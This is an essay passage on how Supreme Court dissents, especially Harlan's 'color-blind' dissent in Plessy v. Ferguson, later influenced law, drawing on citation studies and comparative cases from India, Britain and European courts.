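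Harlan predicted that the decision would encourage further attacks on Black citizens' rights and would in time prove "quite as pernicious" as *Dred Scott*. He had once supported *Dred Scott*. *John Marshall Harlan and the Constitutional Rights of Negroes* (Westin, 1957) describes how Harlan, from a slaveholding Kentucky family, ran for Congress in 1859 as a defender of slave owners. He told voters that *Dred Scott* had settled the question of slavery in the western territories, and that Congress had a duty to protect slave property there. He later opposed the Thirteenth Amendment, which abolished slavery. His biographers generally think that white vigilante violence after the Civil War did much to change his mind.

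### Half a century outside the courts

Hutchison writes that the dissent had "essentially zero influence" on racial thought or policy for its first fifty years. The Supreme Court's citations support this claim with respect to the courts. In *On the Evolution of the Canonical Dissent*, Krishnakumar (2000) found that the Court's later opinions had referred to the dissent 16 times in 10 cases by August 1999. The earliest reference was in 1961, sixty-five years after *Plessy*, and the justices did not quote the dissent often until the late 1980s.

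But citation counts measure only what judges were willing to cite. Peter Canellos, a biographer of Harlan, told Collins in *Greater than Holmes?* that the mainstream press largely ignored Harlan's dissents on race, while Black newspapers discussed them constantly. Frederick Douglass and other Black leaders followed his arguments closely. When Harlan died in 1911, Black congregations around the country held memorial services, and someone read the *Plessy* dissent aloud at the Metropolitan A.M.E. Church in Washington, according to an article by Canellos quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *On the 125th Anniversary of Plessy v. Ferguson*. Hutchison's claim about "racial thought" is therefore too broad, unless it refers to white people's thought.

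Legal scholars were slower to take an interest in Harlan. Westin lists three works on him from the 1910s, then none until 1946. In 1947 Justice Felix Frankfurter, writing about a different constitutional question, still treated Harlan as an eccentric. But in 1949 a law review published "The Coming Vindication of Mr. Justice Harlan". So five years before the Court ruled on school segregation, at least some lawyers had noticed Harlan's dissents and expected them to prevail.

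The official law reports preserved Harlan's dissent, so any lawyer with access to a law library could find it, and Black newspapers and churches gave people a reason to look it up. Beit Shammai's opinions had survived partly because the winning school taught them, whereas Harlan's survived among the people who had lost the case.

### Thurgood Marshall reads it aloud

The NAACP, a civil rights organisation founded in 1909, spent decades challenging segregation in court. Its legal team was led by Thurgood Marshall, who later became the first Black justice of the Supreme Court. Constance Baker Motley, one of his senior lawyers and later a federal judge, recalled that Marshall would read aloud from "Harlan's amazing dissent" when his staff met to discuss new legal theories. She believed that every brief they filed before 1954 quoted it.

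This is a colleague's memory, and her claim about every brief is the kind people exaggerate in tributes. But the main point doesn't depend on her, because the brief that Marshall's team filed in the school cases in 1953 contains the sentence "That the Constitution is color blind is our dedicated belief", which Justice Clarence Thomas quoted in a 2007 school case. The lawyers had found Harlan's principle and presented it to the justices, so retrieval, the third of the four stages, is well documented here.

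It is less clear how much the dissent affected their strategy. Hutchison thinks lawyers became interested in it because the NAACP had made *Plessy* its target. If so, they had already chosen what to overturn and then looked for support. But Motley says the readings took place in meetings about which theories to try, so the dissent may also have influenced the arguments themselves.

The dissent also kept up morale, an effect that citation counts would not show. When Marshall died in 1993, Motley wrote that the dissent had been his "bible" and had affected him more than the Court's own decision against school segregation. Chief Justice Earl Warren wrote that decision for a unanimous Court, whereas Harlan had dissented alone. A lawyer who had to keep bringing cases to hostile courts must have found it useful to know that one justice had already agreed with him.

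### What *Brown* cites and how it reasons

In *Brown v. Board of Education* (1954), the Court held unanimously that states could not segregate public schools by race. Chief Justice Warren wrote that the history of the Fourteenth Amendment did not settle the question, and that the Court could not turn the clock back to 1868, when the states adopted the amendment, or to 1896, when the Court decided *Plessy*. It had to consider the role that public schools had since come to play in American life.

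Warren then argued from the effects of segregation. He cited two 1950 decisions about graduate students, in which the Court had looked beyond buildings and books to factors such as a law school's reputation and a student's chance to talk with classmates. He reasoned that these factors mattered even more for children, and that separating them because of their race gave them "a feeling of inferiority". He cited psychologists and social scientists in a footnote to support this. He rejected any language in *Plessy* to the contrary and concluded that separate schools are inherently unequal.

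An important part of Warren's argument depended on psychologists' findings that segregation harmed children. Harlan's did not, because he held that a state had no power to sort citizens by race. Warren's reasoning was also narrower. It applied to public education and did not declare that *Plessy* was wrong about trains. Krishnakumar describes the Court as distinguishing *Plessy*, on the ground that times had changed, while overruling it in practice. In 1956 the Court extended the result to city buses, which were much closer to Harlan's subject. Its order, only a few lines long, cited *Brown* and two other recent cases but again left Harlan out.

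The one striking overlap in wording between *Brown* and Harlan's dissent is a passage both quote from *Strauder v. West Virginia*, the 1880 case about juries, which says that the Fourteenth Amendment gives Black people a right to exemption from "unfriendly legislation". This doesn't show that Warren borrowed from Harlan, because Warren cites *Strauder* directly and any lawyer working on the amendment would have known the case.

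In *Brown*, Warren did discuss one opinion by Harlan, the 1899 ruling against Black families in *Cumming v. Board of Education*, because he needed to explain why it did not prevent his own ruling.

### Did the dissent cause the change?

Harlan's dissent may have contributed to *Brown v. Board of Education* in 1954 through the NAACP's lawyers, who drew encouragement from it and used its central idea in their brief. There is no direct evidence that it changed any justice's vote, though the justices could have been persuaded by that idea and still have preferred to cite something else, particularly since Warren wanted an opinion that all nine would sign. If Harlan had joined the majority in 1896, Marshall's team would still have had *Strauder*, the 1950 rulings and the psychological research, which the Court actually used. *Brown* would probably have come out the same way, assuming the lawyers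 would have persisted without the encouragement the dissent gave them.

There is better evidence that the dissent supplied language. The words "color blind" appeared in the 1953 brief and later in many judicial opinions. Albion Tourgée, who argued the case for Plessy, had already used the phrase "color-blind justice", which Hutchison calls the likely inspiration for Harlan's metaphor. Few people go back to a losing lawyer's brief, but Harlan's dissent put the idea in the official reports, where later lawyers would find it under a Supreme Court justice's name.

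People's praise for the dissent after *Brown* is the easiest part of its return to document. Six days after the decision, the New York Times ran an editorial headed "Justice Harlan Concurring", which said that his words had in effect become part of the law of the land. Westin, who quotes the editorial, thought the heading appropriate. The heading suggests that Harlan would have agreed with Warren's opinion, but the editorial said only that nothing in the opinion was inconsistent with Harlan's views. It also misreported the vote in *Plessy* as eight to one, when it was seven to one.

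The first Supreme Court opinion to cite the dissent came in 1961, in *Garner v. Louisiana*, a case about Black students who had sat at lunch counters reserved for whites. By then the Court had been striking down segregation laws for seven years. Krishnakumar concludes that the dissent's fame was "a memorial, rather than a source" of the Court's rejection of *Plessy*. She is right about the justices' citations, but her method leaves out the lawyers, who were already using the dissent when it was still risky to admire it.

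### White dominance, Chinese passengers and a closed high school

The paragraph in which Harlan calls the Constitution color-blind begins with a boast that the white race, which considers itself dominant, is dominant in prestige, education, wealth and power. He expects this to continue "for all time" if white people remain true to their heritage and hold fast to constitutional liberty. He turns to equality before the law only after this, in a sentence that begins with "But".

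Hutchison bases his interpretation on that "But", arguing that everything before it concerns society, everything after it concerns law, and Harlan wanted to change only the law. A legal system that ignores a man's surroundings also ignores his poverty. On this reading, Harlan was therefore telling his colleagues that white supremacy could continue without Jim Crow, the system of segregation laws, which he thought would cause conflict at home and embarrass the country abroad.

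The text supports a good part of Hutchison's reading. Harlan plainly expected white dominance to last, and did not complain about it. He also dismissed the worry that shared railway cars would produce social equality, since sharing a jury box had not done so. It is harder to show that he wanted legal equality *because* it would preserve white dominance. He might have been reassuring white readers who feared it would end that dominance, rather than giving his own opinion. Hutchison also has to account for how strongly Harlan condemned the humiliation of Black passengers.

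Later in the dissent, Harlan describes the Chinese as "a race so different from our own" that the United States did not allow its members to become citizens. He objects that Louisiana's law let a Chinese man sit with white passengers but made a Black citizen, who might have risked his life for the Union, a criminal for doing so.

Canellos defends the passage as a legal point. If everyone except Black people could use the white car, then the law's purpose was to exclude Black people, despite its language about equality. He thinks the line sounds insensitive today but does not endorse discrimination. The legal point is good, but Harlan could have made it without stressing how foreign the Chinese were, and he took their exclusion from citizenship for granted. Two years later, in *United States v. Wong Kim Ark*, he joined a dissent that would have denied citizenship to the American-born children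 of Chinese workers. Canellos thinks Harlan was wrong in that case and attributes his vote to a distrust of people who remained subjects of foreign rulers. He points out that Harlan also dissented when the Court refused to protect Chinese victims of white vigilantes in California.

*Cumming* is awkward in a different way, because Harlan wrote for a unanimous Court and his opinion decided the case. A school board in Georgia had closed its high school for Black students and given the building to Black primary pupils, while still supporting high schools for white students. Black parents asked the courts to stop the board from spending money on the white schools until it treated their children equally. The Court refused. Harlan said that closing the white schools would do nothing for the Black students, and that the parents had not proved the board acted out of hostility to their race.

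Historians have called the opinion a puzzle, and Richard Kluger called it "grievous pettifoggery". Hutchison thinks there is no puzzle, because Harlan regarded unequal schooling as one of the social inequalities that the Constitution left alone. Canellos prefers a suggestion by C. Ellen Connally, a former Ohio judge, that Harlan joined the majority so he could write the opinion himself and keep it narrow. If Harlan had dissented, the chief justice might have assigned the opinion to Brown, who could have repeated what he said in *Plessy*.

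Later events lend Connally some support. In *Cumming*, the Court did not rule on segregation itself, since Harlan said the parties had not raised the issue, and in 1954 Warren was able to set the case aside for that reason. This shows that the opinion was narrow, but not that Harlan planned it that way, and his motive made no difference to the result for the families in Georgia.

Harlan's dissent in *Berea College v. Kentucky* (1908) is hard for Hutchison to explain. The Court upheld a law that stopped a private college from teaching Black and white students together. If Harlan thought education lay outside the reach of equal rights, the law should have troubled him less. Hutchison answers that so few Black people attended college that integration there could not threaten white dominance, though he allows that Harlan may have been changing his mind. The simpler explanation is that Harlan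 objected when a law prevented willing people from mixing, as in *Plessy*, but was much less ready to make a government provide equal services. That would account for all three opinions, but it would also mean that his views supported Marshall's campaign less than the famous sentence suggests.

### One sentence, opposed uses

After the 1960s, most American politicians accepted that Harlan had been right about segregation and began to argue about what else he had been right about. Governments and universities had begun to practice affirmative action, taking race into account to help groups that had suffered discrimination. William Bradford Reynolds, who ran the Justice Department's civil rights division under President Reagan, used Harlan's maxim that the Constitution is color-blind to argue against it. So did Justice Antonin Scalia in 1989, when the Court struck down Richmond, Virginia's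 plan to reserve a share of its construction contracts for minority-owned businesses.

Marshall, by then a justice, replied in 1987 that affirmative action was an issue because the Constitution had not been color-blind in the decades between *Plessy* and *Brown*. He still regarded Harlan's principle as an ideal, but he thought a country could not start ignoring race when doing so would leave the damage in place.

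Hutchison sorts scholars of the dissent into three camps. Conservatives take "color-blind" as a ban on any official use of race. Many writers on the left think that Harlan's opposition to caste would have committed him to removing racial inequality more broadly. Others, including Hutchison, think that he used the metaphor to protect white dominance. The conservatives can cite Harlan's denial that any legislature "may have regard to the race of citizens" where civil rights are involved. The second camp can cite his decision to judge Louisiana's law by its purpose of degrading Black people, and the third can cite his boast about white dominance. Harlan never had to decide in *Plessy* whether a state could use race to help the people whom segregation had harmed, and Canellos declines to guess what he would have said.

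The Court has also quoted Harlan's sentence in a case that was not about race. In *Romer v. Evans* (1996), it struck down an amendment to Colorado's constitution that barred the state and its cities from protecting gay people against discrimination. Justice Anthony Kennedy opened the majority opinion with Harlan's words that the Constitution "neither knows nor tolerates classes among citizens", leaving out the first half of the sentence, which is about colour.

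Both sides cited Harlan in *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard* (2023), which ended race-conscious admissions at Harvard and the University of North Carolina, but each relied on a different dissent that supported its argument. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, dissenting, wrote that "Justice Harlan knew better", referring to his dissent in the *Civil Rights Cases* of 1883. There he had defended a federal law against racial discrimination and rejected the complaint that it made Black people special favorites. Chief Justice John Roberts quoted her remark in the majority opinion, answered "Indeed he did", and then quoted the color-blind passage from Harlan's *Plessy* dissent. Justice Thomas wrote a concurrence defending the color-blind Constitution as the original meaning of the Fourteenth Amendment.

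The Court went further in April 2026, when six justices struck down Louisiana's congressional map in *Louisiana v. Callais*. The state had redrawn the map to include a second district with a Black majority because a federal judge thought the Voting Rights Act of 1965 probably required such a district. In the Court's opinion, Justice Samuel Alito repeated the rule from the Harvard case, which had recognised only two sufficient reasons for a government to discriminate by race: preventing serious danger in prisons, and remedying specific past violations of the law. He accepted that complying with the Voting Rights Act can be a third, but interpreted the act so narrowly that it did not justify Louisiana's map. Thomas, concurring, invoked "the ideal of a color-blind Constitution", as NTD's *Supreme Court Restricts Race-Based Redistricting in Louisiana Case* reports.

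On June 2, 2026, the U.S. Supreme Court let Alabama use a map with one majority-Black district, although a lower court had blocked it. The first sentence of the unsigned order, *Allen v. Milligan*, refers to "our colorblind Constitution" without quotation marks or any mention of Harlan or *Plessy*. Roberts had quoted Harlan by name three years earlier, but the majority now used the phrase as an ordinary description of the law. Bloomberg Government's *Conservative Justices Extend 'Colorblind Constitution' Embrace* reminded readers where the words came from.

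The Court adopted Harlan's phrase more clearly than his way of reasoning. He had looked past the equal wording of Louisiana's railway law to what everyone knew it was for. The lower court in the Alabama case did something similar when it found that the legislature had deliberately diluted Black citizens' votes. The majority replied that the judges had failed to presume the legislature's good faith and had mistaken a legal disagreement for hostility. Justice Sonia Sotomayor's dissent adds that the map the lower court wanted to keep had been drawn without any reference to race. A conservative could also draw on Harlan's dissent, and answer that the Voting Rights Act had pushed states into counting voters by race, which his words seem to forbid.

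By July the phrase had appeared in at least four recent Supreme Court opinions, according to Jewish World Review. One of them came in the case that reaffirmed that people born in the United States are citizens, which ABC News described in *The Supreme Court tackled race, history and the law* (2026). Harlan had been on the losing side of that question in 1898, and the Court rejected his view again.

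## How often dissents become law, and by what routes

People who argue that a losing opinion can eventually prevail usually cite Harlan's dissent in *Plessy*. To judge how typical it is, we need to know how many dissents there are and what became of the rest.

### The odds for an average dissent

Dissent is routine at the US Supreme Court. Baird and Jacobi (2009), in *How the Dissent Becomes the Majority*, report that 54 per cent of the cases it decided between 1953 and 1985 had a published dissent. For the longer period up to 2000, the share is about two-thirds.

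The US Supreme Court has overruled about one in a hundred of its decisions. It has decided more than 25,000 cases since 1790, and the Library of Congress lists a few hundred as overruled. If 54 per cent of decisions have a dissent, and the Court only overrules decisions that have one, a typical dissenter has about a 2 per cent chance of seeing the decision overruled. This estimate is rough because justices dissented much less before the 1940s, so the two rates cover different periods, and because the newest decisions have had little time to be overruled.

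Counting formal overrulings also misses some of the change. Epstein, Landes and Liptak (2015), in *The Decision to Depart (or Not) from Constitutional Precedent*, note that the Court can effectively end a precedent without overruling it, by limiting it, questioning it or finding reasons not to apply it. Their example is *Abood v. Detroit Board of Education* (1977), which let public-sector unions charge fees to employees who had not joined. By 2014 the Court had undermined *Abood* twice, and Wisconsin's highest court wrote that its holding "may be alive in our jurisprudence, but it is not well". The Court overruled *Abood* in 2018. Three justices had objected to much of its reasoning in 1977 but none had formally dissented, so a precedent can be overruled even if no justice dissented from the original decision.

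The justices sometimes disagree about whether they have overruled an earlier decision. In 2009 Justice Samuel Alito complained that the Court had just thrown out a 28-year-old rule about car searches. Justice John Paul Stevens, who wrote the 2009 decision, replied that it had not overruled anything.

A more generous measure is to count every dissent that a later majority cites without criticising it. According to SCOTUSblog's *Academic highlight*, Rachael Hinkle and Michael Nelson found 923 such dissents among 5,795 from 1937 to 2014, or about 16 per cent. But a majority may cite a dissent for a minor point, or only to show what the earlier majority had refused to accept, so the share of dissents whose main argument became law is probably much smaller.

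Anyone who looks only at the dissents people still admire will conclude that dissenters tend to be ahead of their time, because few people read the dissents that failed to change the law. Law students read Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes's dissent in *Lochner v. New York* because the country later accepted his view that judges should not strike down economic laws they dislike. Few of them read Justice George Sutherland's 1937 dissent, in which he and three colleagues defended the old doctrine against a minimum wage for women. Sutherland was as sure of himself as Holmes, and more justices agreed with him.

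### Ten citations and the New Deal

A canonical dissent is one that later courts cite as an authority in its own right. Krishnakumar required at least ten favourable references in later Supreme Court opinions for a dissent to qualify. She chose ten because the counts drop sharply around that point, and few other dissents had more than three or four.

| Dissent | Citations she counted | First cited | When the Court abandoned the ruling |
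|---|---|---|---|
| Holmes, *Lochner v. New York* (1905) | 23 or 25 | 1947 | 1937 |
| Holmes, *Abrams v. United States* (1919) | 26 | 1940s | 1969, in effect |
| Holmes, *Gitlow v. New York* (1925) | 12 | 1940s | 1969, in effect |
| Brandeis, *Olmstead v. United States* (1928) | 37 or 52 | 1945 | 1967 |
| Brandeis, *New State Ice Co. v. Liebmann* (1932) | 27 | 1947 | Late 1930s |
| Murphy and Jackson, *Korematsu v. United States* (1944) | 7 and 4 | 1944, by Murphy himself | Not by 2000 |

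Two rows have alternative counts because her footnotes give different numbers, but both dissents are well above the threshold. The two *Korematsu* dissents, which opposed the wartime removal of Japanese Americans from the West Coast, meet it only because she combines their counts. She did not count a justice's repeated citations of himself. Justice Hugo Black's dissent in *Adamson v. California* (1947) appears in twenty later cases, but in fifteen of them Black or a colleague he joined was restating his own position.

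The dates in the table led Krishnakumar to her theory. Before 1937, she argues, the Court thought that admitting mistakes would damage its authority. It preferred to explain old rulings away, so it had no reason to praise the justices who had dissented from them. During the Depression, President Franklin Roosevelt introduced the New Deal, a programme of economic regulation. The Court had been striking down laws of this kind for decades, but in 1937 it began to uphold them. The public had rejected the old doctrine so thoroughly that the justices could no longer pretend to have been consistent.

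The justices first cited Holmes's *Lochner* dissent ten years after the *Lochner* doctrine had fallen, when they no longer needed it to change the law. They used it as a warning against repeating the mistake, and their favourite line was Holmes's remark that the Fourteenth Amendment "does not enact Mr. Herbert Spencer's Social Statics", a Victorian tract in favour of laissez-faire.

The free speech and wiretapping dissents differed in that justices began citing them while the rulings they opposed were still good law. In *Olmstead* the Court had allowed federal agents to tap telephones without a warrant, and Brandeis had dissented, invoking a "right to be let alone". Justices cited his dissent eleven times before the Court overruled *Olmstead* in 1967, often in cases that had nothing to do with telephones. Krishnakumar thinks this made the overruling easier, since the Court could say that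 *Olmstead* had already eroded. Dissents can help to change the law, but in her account this became common only after the New Deal had made Holmes and Brandeis into heroes whose words carried authority.

Her evidence that the practice began after the New Deal is good, but her explanation of why it began is less secure. Dissents became far more common in the 1940s, so the justices had more of them to cite and more separate opinions in which to cite them. That alone might have produced some of the increase in citations, even if the justices' attitude toward the Court's mistakes had not changed.

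### Right in the end but seldom cited

The Supreme Court has sometimes adopted a dissenter's view while rarely citing the dissent. The *Slaughter-House Cases* (1873) concerned a monopoly on slaughtering in New Orleans that Louisiana had given to one company. Justice Stephen Field argued in dissent that the Fourteenth Amendment protected a butcher's right to practise his trade. A generation later, the Court was striking down economic regulation on similar reasoning, yet Krishnakumar found only two Supreme Court opinions from the older period that cite his dissent as an authority. Lower courts were more willing to cite it. In 1903, for example, a federal court in Arkansas quoted Field when it ruled that people have a fundamental right to lease land and accept work.

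The Supreme Court could not easily cite Field without admitting that the *Slaughter-House* majority had been wrong. It based the new economic rights on a different clause of the amendment instead. The justices may well have learned from Field without citing him, so a low citation count does not rule out influence. His victory was also temporary, because the change of 1937 removed the rights he had argued for.

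The two *Dred Scott* dissents have fared no better; she found two cases citing them. The Civil War and the Fourteenth Amendment undid that decision, and once the Constitution made Black Americans citizens, judges had no need to show that Curtis had read the old text correctly. The Sixteenth Amendment likewise authorised the income tax that Harlan had defended in his 1895 dissent, so judges had no need to adopt his reading either. According to Epstein and colleagues, amendments have reversed the Court four times.

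A dissent can also be forgotten when the Court adopts its view quickly. In 1940 the Court let a school board expel children who would not salute the flag, with only Justice Harlan Fiske Stone dissenting. It reversed itself in 1943, in an opinion by Justice Robert Jackson that became one of the most admired in American law. Lawyers quote Jackson rather than Stone, and Krishnakumar found only three cases that cite Stone's dissent. Dissents seem to be remembered best when the ruling they opposed stands long enough for people to come to hate it.

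### Dissents as advice to litigants

The Supreme Court can reopen a question only when somebody brings a case, and Epstein and colleagues find that the justices rarely depart from a precedent unless a party or an outside group asks them to. Baird and Jacobi suggest that dissents help produce such cases, because lawyers can read a dissent as advice about what to argue next time.

Suppose five justices vote for a prisoner who complains about his cell, and four vote against him. One of the five cares about prisoners but also believes that states should run their own prisons. A dissenter writes that the case was really about the powers of the states. Lawyers on the losing side now know how they might win over the justice who holds both views. If they find a case that puts state power at the centre, the minority of four may become a majority of five without anyone changing their mind about prisoners.

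To test this, Baird and Jacobi sorted the Court's cases from 1953 to 1985 into eleven policy areas, such as discrimination, taxation and criminal rights. They looked for dissents that brought up the balance of power between the states and the federal government when the majority had not mentioned it. Such dissents occur in only about 1 per cent of cases. For each area, they used regression to estimate whether a year with more of these dissents led to more majority opinions about federal-state power over the next six years. They expected any effect to take four to six years, since a new dispute has to arise and then move up through the lower courts.

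Six years after each such dissent, the Court decided an average of 0.20 more cases in that area on federal-state grounds. The results also moved in the dissenters' direction. Baird and Jacobi scored each decision by averaging the ideological positions of the justices in the majority, with higher numbers for more conservative ones. Later decisions scored 0.14 higher after a conservative dissent and 0.22 lower after a liberal one. For dissents from 5–4 and 6–3 decisions alone, where one or two votes could change the result, the shifts were larger, at 0.29 and 0.25.

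They call these effects "extremely large" and put them at a quarter or more of a standard deviation, a measure of how much the Court's position typically varied. The standard deviation was 0.74, so 0.22 is a little under a third of it, but 0.14 is only about a fifth.

The statistical tests and a possible alternative explanation are better reasons for caution than the size of the effects. Of the six years tested, only the sixth gave a statistically significant result, and the estimates for the earlier years were small and inconsistent. The finding about the number of cases is significant at the usual 5 per cent level only in a one-sided test, which looks for an increase and ignores the possibility of a decrease. Baird and Jacobi allowed for changes in the ideology of the Court's middle justice and for a general rise in interest in federalism. But several justices might have become interested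 in states' rights in one area of law, and written first dissents about it and then, as cases came along, majority opinions. This would produce the same pattern even if lawyers had not responded to the dissents.

Individual cases can connect a dissent to a later change in law, at least when the later opinion cites the dissent. In 1981 Justice William Brennan argued in dissent in a price-fixing case that claims based on state law should not have ended up in federal court. Six years later the Court took a strict approach to moving cases out of state courts and cited his dissent. Baird and Jacobi use this example to illustrate their theory, but Brennan wrote the later opinion himself, so he probably did not need a litigant to bring the dissent to his attention.

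### The park in Macon

The main example is a park in Macon, Georgia. In his 1911 will, US senator Augustus Bacon left the land to the city as a park for white people only, under a board of seven white managers. The city eventually let Black residents in, and the board sued. The city then gave up its role as trustee so that private trustees could keep the park segregated, and Black residents joined the lawsuit to stop this.

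In *Evans v. Newton* (1966), the Supreme Court sided with the Black residents by six votes to three. Justice William Douglas wrote that the park was public in character and therefore subject to the Fourteenth Amendment, whoever held the title. Justice Hugo Black dissented. He thought the case was about a state's power over wills and trusts, and he found nothing in the Constitution that "compels any city" to keep property it does not want.

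Bacon's heirs then asked for the land back. The Georgia courts agreed that segregation had been an essential part of his gift, and that the gift had failed because the park could no longer be segregated. In *Evans v. Abney* (1970) the Supreme Court upheld their ruling. Justice Black, now writing for the majority, said that the Georgia courts had only applied ordinary state law to a will. The land went to the heirs, and Macon lost a park that both its Black and white residents had been entitled to use.

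Black's argument went from losing to winning in four years, but it is less clear that his dissent was the reason. According to the Court's 1966 opinion, some of the heirs had already asked for the land in case the plan for private trustees failed, so they did not get the idea from him.

Baird and Jacobi also give too much credit to persuasion, stressing that Justice Byron White changed sides. Three justices from the 1966 majority had left the Court by 1970 (Chief Justice Earl Warren, Tom Clark and Abe Fortas), though Baird and Jacobi count only one. Clark's successor, Thurgood Marshall, took no part in the second case, and Fortas's seat was empty. If all nine justices of 1966 had heard that case and only White had switched, Black would have lost again, five to four.

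### Vivid words and long careers

Hinkle and Nelson studied whether justices can make their dissents more influential by writing them differently. They reasoned that a later judge must remember a dissent to use it, and that people remember emotional and unusual language. They used software to count the emotional words in each dissent, after adjusting for words such as "complaint" that are neutral in law. They also counted distinctive words, meaning the rarest tenth of the vocabulary. One example is "umbrella", from Ginsburg's remark that striking down part of the Voting Rights Act was like throwing away your umbrella in a rainstorm because you are not getting wet.

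Dissents with more negative words and more distinctive words had more influence on later law, while positive words made no measurable difference. Whether the justice ended with "I dissent" or "I respectfully dissent" didn't seem to matter either. But justices may keep their sharpest language for big controversies that are likely to come back to the Court, in which case the subject of the dissent would explain some of its influence.

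SCOTUSblog gives the example of Justice Sandra Day O'Connor, who dissented in 1983 when the Court struck down local restrictions on abortion. She proposed asking whether a restriction placed an "undue burden" on the woman, and the Court adopted that test in 1992 in *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*. Her dissent contained 55 negative words and 126 distinctive ones, against averages of 27 and 31. Long opinions contain more words of every kind, so these totals do not show that her style was unusually vivid. A simpler explanation for her success is that she co-wrote the controlling opinion in *Casey* with two other justices.

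In many of the quicker successes, the dissenter was still on the court when it reversed itself. Black dissented in 1942 when the Court denied poor defendants a general right to a lawyer in state trials, and he wrote the opinion that established the right in *Gideon v. Wainwright* (1963). Stevens dissented in 1986 when the Court upheld a law against gay sex. In *Lawrence v. Texas* (2003), he voted with the majority, which said his analysis should have controlled the earlier case. As with Rabbi Joshua and Rabbi Eliezer, the later decision-makers knew the dissenter personally and might have reached the same result without a written record. The record matters more when no one who took part in the original case remains.

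### Abortion and the president's power to fire

Justice White dissented in January 1973, when the Court recognised a constitutional right to abortion in *Roe v. Wade*. He called the decision an "exercise of raw judicial power" and said the question belonged to the people and their legislatures. In June 2022, twenty years after White's death, the Court overruled *Roe* in *Dobbs v. Jackson Women's Health Organization*. Justice Alito, writing for the majority, quoted White's phrase with approval and returned the question to elected representatives.

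The 2022 majority did draw on White's dissent, quoting it and making a matching argument. But the dissent had always been available, and it had not been enough before. In 1992 four justices, including White, wanted to overrule *Roe*, and they fell one vote short. The difference in 2022 was that President Trump had appointed three new justices. Lawyers evidently give more weight to who is on the Court than to past dissents. Mississippi, whose law was at issue, told the Court in 2020 that the case did not require it to overturn *Roe*, but after the third appointment it asked the Court to do so.

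*Dobbs* fits only part of Krishnakumar's theory. In 2000 she predicted that the next canonical dissents would come from morally charged cases, and named as examples *Roe* and the 1986 case in which Stevens had dissented. That was a good forecast, but she expected the public to turn against a ruling first, and in 2022 most Americans told pollsters they wanted to keep *Roe*. The case also shows that a dissent's history is a poor guide to which side it will help. The *Roe* majority had cited Brandeis's *Olmstead* dissent in support of a right to privacy, so the Court drew on one famous dissent to establish the right to abortion and on another to end it. *Dobbs* also ended O'Connor's undue burden test, thirty years after it had become law.

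Justice Antonin Scalia's dissent in *Morrison v. Olson* (1988) may look like a similar success. The Court upheld a law that protected independent prosecutors from being fired by the president, and Scalia alone objected that the Constitution gives the president all of the executive power. Congress let the law expire in 1999. In June 2026, *Trump v. Slaughter* overturned *Humphrey's Executor*, a 90-year-old precedent that had given members of certain independent agencies similar protection (CBS News, *Supreme Court expands presidential firing power, overturning 90-year-old ruling*).

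The result is close to what Scalia wanted, but that does not show that the Court adopted his dissent. According to Paul, Weiss' *Supreme Court Overrules Humphrey's Executor but Preserves the Fed's Independence*, Chief Justice John Roberts began with the text and structure of the Constitution. HR Dive reports that he referred back to *Myers v. United States* (1926), in which a majority had already given the president broad power to remove officials, so he had little need to rely on a dissent. Ballotpedia quotes him as calling *Humphrey's* "a result in search of a rationale". Scalia would probably have agreed with that criticism, but Roberts could have reached it without him.

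The Court decided *Humphrey's* unanimously, so there was no dissent to revive. But Holmes and Brandeis had both dissented in *Myers*. In 1935 the Court moved a good way towards their position, and for ninety years they seemed to have been right about this as well, until the Court ruled against their view again.

### India's detention case

In an example from India, the later court made clear which dissenter it was following. In June 1975 Prime Minister Indira Gandhi's government declared an emergency, jailed many of its opponents without trial and suspended the right to enforce certain constitutional rights in court. Several High Courts ruled that prisoners could still ask a judge whether their detention was lawful. In 1976 the Supreme Court ruled four to one in *ADM Jabalpur v. Shivkant Shukla* that they could not.

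During the hearing, Justice Hans Raj Khanna asked whether there would be any remedy if a police officer killed someone out of personal malice. The government's lawyer answered that, under his argument, there would be none while the emergency lasted. Khanna dissented, holding that a government bound by law may not take a person's life or liberty without legal authority, and that this would be true even if the constitution did not mention the right. He ended with Hughes's appeal to "the intelligence of a future day", a line Ginsburg later used about Curtis. Nine months later, the government passed him over for chief justice in favour of a judge from the majority, and he resigned.

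In 2017 nine judges of the same court decided *Puttaswamy v. Union of India*, which established a constitutional right to privacy. Justice D. Y. Chandrachud, writing for four of them, declared that the 1976 decision was overruled and that the court must accept Khanna's view. He called the reasoning of the four judges in the 1976 majority, who included his father, Y. V. Chandrachud, seriously flawed.

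By that time the danger Khanna had written about had largely passed. Voters threw out Gandhi's government in 1977, and a constitutional amendment soon made it impossible to suspend the right to life and liberty in an emergency. To this extent the tribute in *Puttaswamy* resembles the American citations of Holmes after 1937, which honoured a change that politics had already brought about. But the tribute also counts against Krishnakumar's explanation for the neglect of Curtis, because Indian judges went back to Khanna's dissent even though an amendment had dealt with the problem in India too. Perhaps the dissent was harder to forget because it had ended Khanna's career.

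In 1941, Lord Atkin was the only judge to object when the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, refused to look into the government's reasons for detaining a man without trial. In 1979, Lord Diplock said in the same court that the majority had been wrong and Atkin right.

### Courts that publish no dissents

Courts can reverse themselves without published dissents. The Court of Justice of the European Union has never published one, but it has departed from its own rulings. After the Second World War, Belgium seized the local branch of the German firm that made Hag coffee, so two unrelated companies ended up owning the brand in different countries. In 1974 the Court ruled that the Belgian brand's owner could not keep the German firm's coffee out of its market. In 1990, when the Belgian brand's coffee was being sold into Germany, the Court said it had to reconsider that ruling and let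 the German firm keep the rival product out. In *Keck* (1993), a case about shops selling goods at a loss, it announced that it was deciding "contrary to what has previously been decided".

If any judges had opposed the 1974 ruling, the judges of 1990 had no access to their reasons. But the Court's Advocate General, Francis Jacobs, urged it in a public opinion to admit that it was abandoning its earlier doctrine. In France, the Conseil d'État, the highest administrative court, publishes no dissents either. For two decades it refused to set aside statutes that conflicted with earlier treaties. It began to do so in 1989, after a member of the court, Patrick Frydman, argued for this in a public opinion. By then France's highest civil court had been setting such statutes aside for fourteen years.

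Such outside criticism also matters in the United States. Epstein and colleagues examined 628 cases from 2005 to 2014 to see what made the Supreme Court depart from its precedents. Criticism of the precedent by lower courts and lawyers, which need not come from a dissent, was a stronger and more consistent predictor than whether the precedent interpreted the Constitution. The justices often say they are more willing to depart from constitutional precedents, because Congress cannot correct those mistakes with an ordinary law, but the evidence for this was inconclusive.

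## Who chooses among recorded minority views

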